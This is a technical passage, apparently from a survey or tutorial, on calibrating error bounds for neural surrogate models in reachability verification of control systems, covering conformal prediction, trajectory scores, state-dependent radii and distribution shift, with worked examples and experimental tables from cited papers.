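Huang and colleagues use the standard deviations of the errors on training runs. This suits their experiments, where the errors come mostly from noise with an average of zero. In the running example, the surrogate always predicts too low. Standard deviations leave out this average error, so they are a poor measure of how it grows. The largest training errors include it, and using them gives a tighter tube at later steps.

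The growth multipliers Mₖ would be poor scales here because the normalized error would be largest at the first step. That would make q 0.0348 and the tube as wide as the propagated one.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the scales by optimization. Their score is the largest of the weighted errors wₜEₜ, where the weight wₜ corresponds to 1/σₜ. They use part of the calibration data to find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that minimize the (1 − α)-quantile of the scores. They then compute the conformal quantile C on the remaining runs, and the radius at step t is C/wₜ.

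The optimization problem contains a maximum and a quantile. Cleaveland and colleagues replace the maximum with the linear conditions that the score is at least wₜEₜ for every t, and prove that this does not change the optimal value. A quantile is the solution of a linear program, so they insert that program's optimality conditions, some of which require the product of two variables to be zero. The result is a linear complementarity program. On one task, solving it took 0.21 seconds on average, compared with 0.53 seconds for an exact version with integer variables.

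The objective favours small radii at early steps. Since the weights sum to one, C equals 1/(1/r₁ + … + 1/r_T), where rₜ is the radius at step t and T is the number of steps. Minimising C therefore maximises the sum of the reciprocals. Reducing an early radius from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 50 to this sum, while reducing a late one from 1 to 0.1 adds only 9. A different objective is probably better if the main concern is a collision near the end of the horizon.

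### Training the scales with the surrogate

In their 2024 method, Hashemi and colleagues minimise the sum of the box's half-widths instead, and they train the scales together with the network. Engineers usually train surrogates on the mean squared error, but the radius depends on the few runs with very large errors, so the training should target the quantile directly. They add a trainable number q and include the following term for each run:

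(1 − α)·max(S − q, 0) + α·max(q − S, 0).

A small increase in q reduces this loss by 1 − α per unit for each score above q and increases it by α per unit for each score below. The two effects balance when a fraction α of the scores exceed q, so training pushes q towards the (1 − α)-quantile. A second term is the total of the half-widths, which equals q times the sum of the scales. Training adjusts the network, the scales and q together to minimize a weighted sum of both terms.

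After training, a linear program uses new runs to tighten the scales. For each variable and step, it sets the new scale to the largest ratio, across these runs, of the error to the run's overall score. This leaves the runs' scores unchanged and never increases a scale. Hashemi and colleagues then calibrate on another set of runs, because the earlier ones influenced the scales.

One experiment compared quantile training with mean squared error on a two-state periodic system, using 100,000 training runs of 50 steps. Quantile training gave a visibly tighter tube. At a target of 95%, 95.05% of test scores were within the threshold, and the tube contained 96.31% of test runs. However, the scales for the network trained on mean squared error came from the largest training errors, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the scales.

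### Evidence on how much the choice matters

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their weighted score with a union bound over steps, using a target coverage of 95% and repeating each experiment 100 times. For predictions of pedestrian positions over 20 steps, average coverage was 95.6% with the weighted score and 99.5% with the union bound. For the altitude of an F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the averages were 95.3% and 99.3%. The weighted score gave smaller regions on both tasks.

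The reduction in size was greater for the pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues suggest this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails, and the measured quantiles support this. With 646 calibration runs and 20 steps, a union bound has to use the largest error at each step. For the weighted score, they reserved 50 runs for choosing the weights and used the 29th largest of the other 596 scores. The difference between these ranks matters most when a few runs have exceptionally large errors.

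On the F16 task, reserving 400 of the 1,000 runs for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller. But it left fewer runs for calibration, and the standard deviation of the coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each choice separately. Their surrogate is a linear model fitted by least squares, not a neural network, and the plant is again the five-state linear system over five steps. Replacing the accumulated error with one-step residuals made the volume of the final set 11 times as large, which in five dimensions makes it about 1.6 times as wide in a typical direction. Independent errors partly cancel when summed, so the sum of five errors of equal size has a standard deviation only about 2.2 times that of one, but the recursion adds all five radii in full.

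When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.10 in one state and 0.005 in the other four, omitting the scales made the volume 554 times as large and the width in a typical direction about 3.5 times as large (medians over 1,000 calibration sets). Without the scales, all states share one radius, and a radius large enough for the noisy state is far too large for the others. With 50 steps and the same 100 calibration runs, the share of scores within the threshold fell below 95% in 3.5% of calibrations, about as often as with five steps.

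Ma and colleagues found much less benefit from the trajectory score. They computed lower bounds on the probability of safety in seven control tasks, using both a union bound and the weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues. The two results were nearly the same in most tasks, and the union bound did better for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. Ma and colleagues explain that their trained systems have error bounds of similar size at all steps, so the optimal weights are nearly uniform, and they say uniform weights correspond to the union bound.

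This explanation seems incomplete, because uniform weights do not turn the trajectory score into a union bound. With a failure probability of 10%, 50 steps and 1,000 runs, the union bound uses the second largest error at each step. The trajectory method uses 100 runs to choose the weights, then takes the 90th largest of the other 900 scores. These values are close only if the errors have short tails, or if the large errors at different steps come from different runs.

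The number of verified starts may also fail to reflect a difference in tube width, since a wider tube verifies just as many starts if the unsafe region is far away. On the quadrotor, weights estimated from only 100 runs may have been worse than the separate radii that the union bound provides automatically. An engineer with plenty of runs and short-tailed errors could reasonably use the simpler union bound.

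### Networks that predict the whole trajectory

A surrogate can also take the starting state as its input and return all K later states. The verifier then passes the starting set through the network once instead of K times, so the over-approximation does not build up from step to step. The proof for one score per run applies unchanged, with eₖⱼ as the difference between the true trajectory and the network's output. The proof does not require that the current state determine the next one, so it also covers plants with hidden delays or memory.

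In the running example, the linear function 0.808x₀ − 0.1335 predicts the state at step ten to within 0.004 for every starting state in [0.4, 0.6]. Widening its range by 0.004 on each side gives the interval [0.186, 0.355], and the true one is [0.194, 0.355]. Some of this improvement comes from fitting a new function, and a better one-step surrogate would also help. But a direct prediction needs to be accurate only for these starting states, and its errors do not feed into later predictions.

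The disadvantage is the size of the network, which needs 1,200 outputs for a 12-state quadcopter over 100 steps. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues considered this impractical to train, so they trained on every second step and interpolated the steps between. Training on 40,000 runs took 124 minutes, and computing the surrogate's reachable sets took 160 seconds.

Their target was 99.99% coverage, which takes at least 9,999 calibration runs with a single score. They used 20,000. The component-wise method from 2023 would have needed 24 million by their formula, or about 12 million by the rank condition above. In tests, 99.99% of 300,000 scores were within the threshold, and the tube contained all 10,000 runs they checked. But a guarantee for one particular calibration set would have needed more data. With 20,000 runs, the threshold is the second largest score, and there is a 41% chance that its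 true coverage is below 99.99%.

*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) divides the trajectory into segments and trains a small network for each. Every network receives the trajectory's starting state, so no errors pass from one segment to the next, and the networks can be trained in parallel. The same quadcopter task used 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 24 neurons. They were small enough for exact set computation, which took 1.43 seconds per network, whereas the single large network had required an over-approximation.

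This approach extends to much longer horizons. A quadcopter example with a time step of one millisecond uses 451 trained networks, and interpolation between them, to compute reachable sets for steps 500 to 5,000. A car powertrain example with 27 states and 4,000 steps uses 400 networks and 10,000 calibration runs. A union bound over the powertrain example's 108,000 errors, one for each state at each step, would need at least 2,159,999 runs for 95% coverage.

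### Shifting and rotating the error box

The boxes so far are centred at zero and aligned with the state variables, and both restrictions can make them larger than necessary. Suppose the errors in two variables nearly agree, so that their sum lies within ±2 and their difference within ±0.1. A rectangle along the diagonal can cover these errors with an area of 0.4, but the smallest box aligned with the variables has an area of 4.4.

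*PCA-DDReach* removes both restrictions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. For each segment:

1. Compute the average error and the covariance matrix of the errors on the training runs.
2. Subtract the average from each error and express the result in the coordinates given by the matrix's eigenvectors.
3. Use the largest training value of each new coordinate as its scale.
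4. Take the largest normalized coordinate over all segments as the run's score, and calibrate it on new runs.

The coordinate change is reversible, so bounding the new coordinates still gives a set that contains the original errors. The guarantee has the same form as before.

With one state variable and one step per segment, there is nothing to rotate, but shifting the centre still narrows the tube. In the running example, the average error at step ten is 0.095, and the error set becomes [0.049, 0.140]. The tube at that step is then [0.189, 0.349], compared with [−0.002, 0.350] for the centred box. Both tubes have 95% coverage over all ten steps.

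On the repeated quadcopter task, Hashemi and colleagues obtained a tighter tube than with their 2024 method. They credit both the new error boxes and the exact set computation, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

*Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* (Chaabra, 2025) calibrates the lower and upper errors separately, the remedy described in the previous section. The method also restarts the surrogate from the current state as the system runs, and it uses a separate scaling factor for each number of steps ahead.

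Using separate lower and upper quantiles doubles the number of radii. With 12 states and 50 steps, there are 1,200 radii, and a union bound over them would require at least 23,999 runs for 95% coverage. The engineer can avoid this by using a single score, the largest normalized error across all variables and steps. Each variable and step has two scales chosen from the training data, one for errors above the prediction and one for errors below.

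Restarting the surrogate also makes the coverage probability apply to each tube, not to the whole run. If a controller computes 100 tubes during a run and each has 95% coverage, about five will fail on average. This may be acceptable for an early warning system that soon computes a new tube. If all the tubes have to hold, the score should be the largest normalized error across all restarts in the run, and each calibration run should include the same restarts.

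### Where a calibrated accumulated error stops being valid

A radius for accumulated error is valid only up to the horizon used in calibration, and only for the same rollout procedure. In the running example, the calibration runs last ten steps and provide no error at step eleven, so the tube has to stop at step ten. A one-step surrogate can be rolled out further without retraining, but the additional steps need their own calibration. Recording 20-step runs provides the data for this without increasing the minimum number of runs. A shorter horizon requires no new data, because a tube that holds for ten steps also holds for the first five.

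The engineer also cannot join two ten-step tubes end to end, because the calibration runs started in [0.4, 0.6] and the plant is in [0.194, 0.355] after ten steps. Errors from those lower states are smaller on this plant, but they could be larger on another, and the engineer would not see this in the original calibration runs.

For each calibration run, Kim and colleagues record the camera images, the planned inputs and the resulting motion. Their guarantee also requires the next plan to come from the same procedure as the calibration plans. It does not cover all the candidate plans that the planner compares before choosing one. If the tubes for 5 of 100 candidates miss the true motion, the planner may choose one of those five because its prediction is too optimistic. In 288 parking trials, the complete method violated no constraints, although its backup manoeuvres may have contributed to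 this result.

A sound one-step bound applies to any controller, plan and horizon within its domain of validity. The recursion can also use a one-step radius from conformal prediction for many different plans, but the engineer then has to justify that the residuals under those plans follow the calibration distribution.

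## One error radius everywhere or one that depends on the state

A single error radius has to cover the worst residual anywhere in the domain, which often occurs in a corner with little data. In the running example, the residual 0.1x² averages 0.033 over [−1, 1], but the radius has to be 0.1 because the residual reaches that value at the two endpoints. The problem grows with dimension. In a box with six variables, the states that have every variable in the outer tenth of its range make up a millionth of the volume, but they can determine the radius for the whole box.

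A radius ε(x) that varies with the state avoids this. The induction behind the tube recursion still works, because it uses the residual only at the true state xₖ, where it is at most ε(xₖ). The next set must contain ĝ(x) + d for every x in Rₖ and every d of size at most ε(x). A tool cannot treat infinitely many states one by one, so it either inflates the whole image of Rₖ by the largest value of ε(x) on Rₖ, or splits Rₖ into pieces and inflates the image of each piece by the largest value of ε(x) on that piece.

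### Three tubes for the same surrogate

The table shows the running example at step ten, starting from [0.4, 0.6]:

| Error radius | Tube at step ten | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, valid on [−1, 1] | [−0.512, 0.861] | 1.37 |
| 0.036, valid on [−0.6, 0.6] | [−0.095, 0.444] | 0.54 |
| Recomputed from each set | [−0.006, 0.355] | 0.36 |
| True interval | [0.194, 0.355] | 0.16 |

The radius 0.036 bounds the residual only for |x| ≤ 0.6, so the second tube must stay within that range. One step takes an upper end of 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.036 = 0.576, and the lower end stays above −0.6 in the same way. The tube therefore never leaves this range, and the smaller radius is justified for any number of steps. The guarantee is sound here because the radius follows from the formula for the residual rather than from recorded runs.

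For the third tube, the analyst recomputes the radius at every step as the largest value of 0.1x² on the current set. The radius falls from 0.036 at the first step to 0.014 at the tenth. The tube's upper end is exact because the residual is largest there and has the sign that the tube allows for.

Over longer horizons, the three tubes differ even more. The first approaches [−1, 1] and the second [−0.36, 0.36], while the third shrinks to the point 0, as the plant's reachable set does.

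A varying radius can also make a tube grow without limit, because a wider set has a larger radius, which widens the next set. Suppose the plant starts at −1.05 and the analyst knows that 0.1x² also bounds the residual there. The plant moves to −0.835 and then towards 0, but the tube's lower end moves to −1.055, then −1.061, and keeps decreasing. In the growth formula, the Lipschitz constant of ε(x) adds to that of the surrogate, giving 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 near the ends of [−1, 1].

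### Radii that hold at every state

An analyst who has a reference model can get ε(x) from the certified boxes described earlier. Mathiesen and colleagues note that using a different ε on each box makes the model error a state-dependent disturbance. The guarantee remains sound as long as the tube stays inside the certified boxes.

We divide the running example's domain into cells 0.1 wide and use the largest residual in each cell as its radius. If each step uses the largest radius among the cells that the current set touches, the reachable set at step ten is [−0.057, 0.406]. At step five, the set's upper end is 0.5017, which is 0.0017 past the cell border at 0.5, so the radius for the whole set is 0.036 instead of 0.025.

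If we split the set at the cell borders, inflate each piece separately and enclose the results in one interval, we get [0.092, 0.406]. The lower end improves because smaller states get smaller radii. As the cells get finer, the tube approaches [0.107, 0.355]. The remaining gap between its lower end and the true one comes from allowing errors in both directions.

The extra pieces take little computation in one dimension, but in six dimensions a box that straddles one border in each variable splits into 64 pieces. If the tool does not merge them, each piece may split again at the next step.

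A Lipschitz constant L also gives a varying radius, without any cells. In the earlier example with 21 samples, ε(x) can be the smallest of the samples' bounds at x. Its maximum, 0.1005, was the uniform radius, but between 0.3 and 0.4 it never exceeds 0.0225. Using the largest ε(x) on each reachable set as the radius for the next step gives [−0.059, 0.407] at step ten. Over longer horizons, this tube shrinks towards [−0.105, 0.105] instead of leaving the domain. The guarantee still depends on L being a valid Lipschitz constant.

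### A conformal radius for each region

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) calibrate a separate radius for each region of the state space. The radii apply to perception error in a control loop whose dynamics are known. A network estimates a quantity such as position from a camera image, and the controller acts on the estimate. When the state is in region i, the verifier adds an interval [−ηᵢ, ηᵢ] to the measurement. The perception error takes the place of a surrogate's residual, but it enters through the controller.

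They assemble the guarantee as follows, for M regions and a total failure probability α:

1. For each calibration run and each region, record the largest perception error while the run was in that region.
2. Set ηᵢ to the conformal quantile of these scores with failure probability α/M.
3. Add up the failure probabilities. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run has no error above the radius of the region it is in, at any step.
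4. Compute the tube for the worst case within these radii. It contains every run whose errors respect them.

The regions are boxes, and an optimiser chooses their borders using data from separate runs. It minimises a weighted sum of the radii over all recorded states, so regions with more recorded states count more. A state at step t has weight 0.9ᵗ, because an early error has more time to spread through the tube. Waite and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which changes one partition at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best partitions in a population.

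They tested the method on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to climb a hill. A convolutional network estimates the position, and the controller also receives the true velocity. They recorded 4,000 runs with blurred images, although the network had trained on images without blur. Of these, 500 went to choosing the regions, 1,500 to calibration and 2,000 to testing. The target was 95% coverage over 90 steps. The table gives the size of the largest set in the tube, with the genetic algorithm and time weighting for the optimised borders:

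| Regions | Equal regions | Optimised regions | Average time, optimised (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 |

With seven optimised regions, the largest set was about an eighth of the size obtained with one radius everywhere. The placement of the borders matters as much as their number, since five equal regions did much worse than four. The weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues, which lets the radius vary with the time step, is a fairer baseline than a single radius. Its largest set had a size of 0.225 and took 1,044 seconds, a better result than with two optimised regions but worse than with three or more.

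Seven regions took five times as long because the verifier splits any set that straddles regions and follows each piece as a separate branch. The run would have taken 11,605 seconds if the verifier had not removed branches that lie inside others. Enlarging some sets to cover others let it remove more branches, which reduced the time to 3,096 seconds but increased the largest set to 0.154.

A radius that depends on the time step avoids this branching, since all the states in one set belong to the same step. Huang and colleagues do the same with the surrogate, fitting a separate affine model at each step. On their two-state plant with a square root, using a single linear model instead made the area of the final set 2.8 times as large. The ratio ranged from 1.1 for a weak nonlinearity to 67 for a strong one. Models defined on regions of the state space would require splitting the sets at the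 borders, which they leave to future work.

### How much the regions gain over time steps

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, repeated the Mountain Car comparison with a stronger baseline. Using 200 runs instead of 100 to choose the time weights reduced the baseline's largest set to 0.177, so the advantage of seven regions shrank from 49% to 35%. Seven regions also reduced the sum of the set sizes over all steps by 21%, from 5.508 to 4.360, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

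They also let the failure probabilities differ between regions, as long as the total was α, but this helped little. With two regions the summed size fell from 9.845 to 9.496, and with seven it did not improve.

The second test was a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through a corner using lidar. Four cuts along one axis and three along the other made 20 regions, nine of which contained data. The total area of the sets was 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based radii, and the verified distance to the wall improved from 20 cm to 21 cm. The regions probably helped so little because all the runs reach the corner at about the same time, so the time step already indicates where the car is. Regions should help more when runs pass through the difficult places at different times.

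The car's controller switches between full left and full right, which causes most of the branching. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by grouping those with nearby midpoints and enclosing each group in one set. With at most 300 branches per step, the analysis took 213 hours. A limit of 25 reduced this to 49 hours, but the area rose to 3.885 m² and the verified distance fell to 9 cm.

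Dividing the failure budget among the regions also makes the radii conservative. On the racing car, the regional radii held for 97.5% of test runs, above the 95% target. Geng and colleagues suggest avoiding the union bound by optimising weights over regions, as Cleaveland and colleagues do over time steps. The score would be the largest ratio of an error to its region's scale, so a single quantile would cover all the regions.

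### How many runs each region needs

Geng and colleagues compute a region's scores from the runs that visit it. With nine equal budgets and α = 0.05, at least 179 runs must visit each region, or its radius is infinite. The optimiser avoids partitions that contain such a region. They merge each box that no run visited into the neighbouring region with the smallest radius. This does not harm coverage if they merge before calibrating, but the radius in such a box is not based on any measurements taken there.

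An engineer could instead give a run a score of zero in every region it does not visit. Then 179 runs in total are enough, however rarely runs visit some regions. But if fewer than 0.56% of runs enter a region, that region's error radius may be zero. The coverage guarantee would still hold, because those runs could all fail without exceeding the allowed failure rate, but the tube would be useless for checking them.

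The same procedure works for a surrogate if the score is the largest one-step residual in each region. In the running example, runs from [0.4, 0.6] pass through five cells of width 0.1, so each cell gets a failure probability of 0.01. With many calibration runs, the tube at step ten ends at about 0.405, compared with 0.436 for a single one-step radius at the same 95% coverage. This procedure does not work for accumulated error, which depends on the run's past states as well as its current one. The engineer can instead calibrate accumulated error by starting region, as in the section on conformal prediction. The failure probability then doesn't have to be divided among regions, because each run starts in exactly one.

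### Simple controllers that stand in for a large one

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) calibrate the error bound by starting region, but their surrogate replaces the controller, not the plant. The original controller is a large network that reads images, and closed-loop verifiers cannot handle thousands of pixel inputs. Geng and colleagues therefore train small networks to imitate the controller from the state alone, each for part of the starting set. Training reduces the imitation error and the small networks' Lipschitz constants, which keeps the reachable tube tight.

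A verifier computes the tube with the small controllers, and a conformal bound on the discrepancy between the two loops then enlarges the tube. The bound can apply to trajectories or to actions. The trajectory version enlarges each finished set by the largest distance between the two loops' states when both start from the same state. The action version widens the control input at every step by the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs, and the verifier has to propagate the effect through later steps.

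They used 60 runs per region, so the 95% radius is the third largest discrepancy. Where the discrepancy exceeds a chosen threshold, the method divides the region at its midpoints and trains new controllers to a stricter accuracy. The pendulum and the cart-pole used four small controllers each, and Mountain Car used ten. The table gives the percentage of truly safe starting cells that each version verified:

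| System | Trajectories, one controller | Trajectories, several | Actions, one controller | Actions, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Mountain Car | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Cart-pole | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |

Regional controllers helped the action version most, because one small network could not match the large network's actions everywhere. The trajectory version was better throughout. With several controllers, at least 97.9% of the cells that either version classified as safe were safe in simulation.

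Calibrating on random starts shows that a random run stays inside the enlarged tube with probability 1 − α. This does not support the theorems' stronger conclusion that the enlarged tube contains the complete reachable tube of the original loop with that probability.

### Dividing errors by a predicted width

The radius can also vary smoothly with the state. The engineer chooses a positive function σ(x) that predicts the size of the residual at x, and scores each run by the largest ratio |r(xₖ)|/σ(xₖ) over its steps. If q is the conformal quantile of these scores, then with probability at least 1 − α a new run's residual stays within q·σ(xₖ) at every step. The time-step scales of the previous section work the same way, but depend on the step instead of the state. Because all states share one quantile, the engineer does not have to divide α among regions.

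The coverage again holds for any σ chosen before calibration. In the running example, σ(x) = x² would be perfect, because every run would score 0.1 and the radius would equal the residual. The cruder choice σ(x) = |x| gives q = 0.059, and the tube at step ten ends at 0.395, which is above the true value of 0.355 but below the 0.436 that a constant one-step radius gives.

A neural network can learn σ, but its output carries no guarantee until it is calibrated. Ma and colleagues train such a network on states and actions, with a loss that rewards small error boxes and penalises coverage below the 90% target. Counting covered transitions gives no gradient, so they replace the count with a smooth function. As printed, that function never exceeds 0.73, even for infinitely wide boxes, so the coverage penalty never vanishes. This does not affect their safety figures, because they use the network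 only to train the controller and compute the final radii from separate runs.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) propagates a tube through learned dynamics by linearising them at each step, and corrects for the linearisation, which alone would make the tube too small. The paper proves that the tube contains the reachable sets under stated assumptions, which a user would have to justify for their own network.

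A learned width σ also adds work for the verifier, which has to bound σ over every set in the tube. Evaluating σ only at the centre of a set is not enough if σ is larger elsewhere in the set.

### Calibrating around a planned state

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* computes an error set for learned dynamics at each planned state and input. A network predicts a covariance matrix there that defines an ellipsoid, and calibration sets the ellipsoid's size. A calibration point at distance d has weight ρᵈ, for some ρ of at most 1, so nearby points count more.

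As published, the score divides every calibration error by the covariance predicted at the planned state, not at the calibration point's own state. Doubling the predicted covariance would therefore shrink the quantile and leave the ellipsoid unchanged. The network determines only the ellipsoid's shape, and its size comes from the errors at nearby calibration points.

The experiments divide a failure probability of 0.1 equally over 15 steps, so the ellipsoid is finite only if the weights of the calibration points add up to at least 149. Far from the data, the weights reach that total only if ρ is close to 1, which makes distant points count almost as much as near ones.

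The ellipsoid must also cover the error at every state in the tube around the plan. A sound method would take the largest radius over that set. The theorem in the paper instead subtracts an extra failure probability that grows with the longest axis of the tube. The theorem assumes that the distribution of scores changes gradually with the state, as measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

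This assumption conflicts with the paper's plant model, which is deterministic. Without noise, the score at each state is a fixed number, and the distributions of two different fixed numbers have total variation distance 1, however close the numbers are. The assumption therefore fails unless neighbouring errors are exactly equal, so the stated probability should not serve as a safety guarantee for such a plant.

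The ellipsoids may still help a planner. In simulations of a car that had to cross a region without training data, the planner succeeded in all ten runs with ellipsoids, in nine with balls and in eight with no error bound. Ten runs are too few to rank the three methods. On a 12-state quadcopter, the planner succeeded in eight of ten runs with ellipsoids and in four without an error bound. Each planning step took 222 milliseconds with ellipsoids and 63 without an error bound.

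## When the deployed loop differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction and the holdout test both judge a new run by recorded ones, so their guarantees hold only if the new run comes from the same distribution. Many ordinary engineering changes alter that distribution. In the running example, a radius of 0.140 covers 95% of the accumulated errors at step ten. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was during calibration:

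| Change | Errors at step ten | Share within 0.140 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 to 0.146 | 95% |
| Starts from [0.5, 0.7] instead of [0.4, 0.6] | 0.092 to 0.220 | 45% |
| Controller −0.05x instead of −0.1x | 0.115 to 0.325 | 16% |
| Surrogate with the extra absolute-value term | 0.206 to 0.245 | 0% |
| Plant with coefficient 0.15 instead of 0.1 | 0.097 to 0.307 | 29% |

The last row represents a move from simulator to hardware when the simulator has the wrong coefficient. The row above it uses the improved surrogate from the section on reference models. Its largest one-step residual on [−1, 1] is a quarter of the original's, yet every run exceeds the old radius. This happens because the surrogate predicts that positive states stay constant and its errors do not decay. Retraining therefore requires a new calibration even when the new network is more accurate by the usual measure.

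A sound bound over a domain still holds when the controller changes, so no new runs are necessary. The residual is 0.1x² whatever the input, so ε = 0.1 remains valid on [−1, 1] under u = −0.05x. The tube from [0.4, 0.6] is valid for six steps and leaves the domain at the seventh. If the analyst recomputes the radius from each set, the tube at step ten is [−0.086, 0.685], and the plant's largest state is also 0.685. The bound applies to new starting states too, as long as the tube stays in the domain, but a new surrogate requires a new proof, and a different plant requires an allowance for the difference.

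### Controllers built from their own error bound

Some controllers take the error bound as an input, so a change of distribution is unavoidable. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) calibrates a bound on a learned model's error, then designs a controller that tolerates errors up to that bound. The new controller produces different trajectories, on which the model may have larger errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which safety then fails.

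In the counterexample, the system is safe while x ≥ 0, and initial states are drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. The model is ẋ = u, but the plant follows ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the model gets the sign of the input's effect wrong. With the example's free constants set to 1, the calibration runs use u = −1. The state rises, every run is safe, and the model error stays below 6.3 in 95% of runs. The new controller must satisfy u + x ≥ 6.3, which would keep x from becoming negative if the model error were at most 6.3. On the plant, this large positive input drives the state down, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.14 time units. The model error is now at least 12.6 in every run, twice the bound used in the controller's constraint.

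The calibrated guarantee is valid for a fixed controller, which suggests a simple acceptance test. The engineer chooses a margin r, builds the controller with it, records runs under that controller, and accepts the controller if the conformal quantile of the model error on those runs is at most r. But the controller has to run before anyone knows whether it is safe.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the controller in episodes. In each episode, they calibrate on runs of the current controller, then bound how much any run's model error can grow when the margin changes. The new margin has to cover the old quantile plus that growth. The same idea works for a tube. In the running example, changing the controller from −0.1x to −0.09x raises the step-ten error by at most 0.026 for any start in [0.4, 0.6], so a radius of 0.166 has at least 95% coverage under the new controller. The growth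 bound assumes some knowledge of how strongly the plant reacts to a changed input.

### An experiment with four test conditions

Huang and colleagues measured how much coverage three kinds of calibrated set lose when the test runs differ from the calibration runs. They used their five-state linear system over five steps, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Each state started between 0.9 and 1.1, and the input ranged from 9.75 to 10.25. They recorded 100 training runs and 100 calibration runs with uniformly random starts and inputs, aimed for 95% coverage, and repeated the calibration 20 times.

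The three methods differ in what they calibrate:

- **Prediction error:** the difference between the state and a surrogate rollout that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs.
- **Distance to the predicted set:** how far the state lies outside the set of all predictions, which is zero for any state inside it.
- **State box:** a box around the average training state, with no model.

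The table gives the average percentage of test runs that stayed inside the sets at every step:

| Test runs | Prediction error | Distance to predicted set | State box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts at corners of the starting set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Inputs from a feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start with an extreme constant input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

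For the last row, Huang and colleagues chose the corner and the input that take the noise-free plant farthest from the centre. The state box did worst in this condition, but the model-based alternative did slightly worse with corner starts alone.

Both kinds of direct calibration fail because uniform draws almost never start near a corner. Only one draw in 100,000 has all five variables in the outer tenth of their ranges. Runs that start there stay close to the boundary of the predicted set, where a little noise is enough to take them outside. When a run is in the middle of the set, noise rarely pushes it out, so its score is zero or small.

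The sets calibrated on prediction error had about six times the volume of the others. In five dimensions, this makes them only about 1.4 times as wide in a typical direction, a small increase in exchange for keeping coverage when the controller changes. However, coverage was near-perfect partly because the tube is larger than it needs to be. The share of runs whose score was within the threshold is a better test of the method, and it also stayed nearly constant, between 97.7% and 98.1% in all four conditions.

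### Why the prediction error hardly changed

Let the plant be x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with noise w whose distribution does not depend on the state or input. Let the surrogate be Ãx + B̃u. If the surrogate receives the inputs that the plant actually received, the accumulated error e = x − x̂ satisfies

eₖ₊₁ = A·eₖ + (A − Ã)x̂ₖ + (B − B̃)uₖ + wₖ.

The input appears only in a term multiplied by the model error. With a perfect model, both middle terms vanish and the error consists only of noise propagated through A, so its distribution is the same for every initial state and controller.

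This works only if the surrogate receives the recorded inputs. If it computed its own inputs from its predicted states, as in the running example, the feedback would affect how errors grow. With recorded inputs, the tube must allow for every permitted input sequence, so the stabilising effect of feedback cannot narrow it.

With an imperfect model, e is the sum of a noise part and a model part. Suppose the model part contributes at most ρ to the score for all permitted starts and inputs. Huang and colleagues prove that raising the calibrated threshold from q to q + 2ρ makes the guarantee valid for every new controller and starting distribution within those limits. The calibration scores may be up to ρ smaller than the scores of the noise alone, so the right threshold for the noise is at most q + ρ. In a new run, the model part can add another ρ. For instance, if q is 3.0 standard deviations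 and ρ is 0.2, the corrected threshold is 3.4.

They did not apply this correction in the experiment and leave a data-driven bound on ρ to future work. They therefore observed coverage above 95% under the changed conditions with a well-estimated model, but did not prove that it had to stay above that level.

The argument weakens for a neural surrogate of a nonlinear plant. The error then satisfies

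eₖ₊₁ = [f(xₖ, uₖ) − f(x̂ₖ, uₖ)] + r(x̂ₖ, uₖ) + wₖ,

where r is the surrogate's error. The bracket depends on where the plant is, even if the surrogate is perfect. Take the plant x + 0.1x² + u with small added noise. Near x = 0, an early disturbance keeps its size, but near x = 1 it grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or 6.2 over ten steps. A controller that holds the state near 1 therefore produces much larger accumulated errors than one that holds it near 0, and no improvement to the surrogate changes this.

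One-step residuals avoid the problem, because each measured residual is r(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ. If the size of r is at most ρ throughout the domain, a one-step radius of q + 2ρ is valid for any controller that keeps the tube in the domain, and the recursion turns that radius into a tube. But this method needs a sound bound on r and is useful only when the noise is larger than the model error. In the running example, which has no noise, q = 0.035 and ρ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.235, although a radius of 0.1 would be enough.

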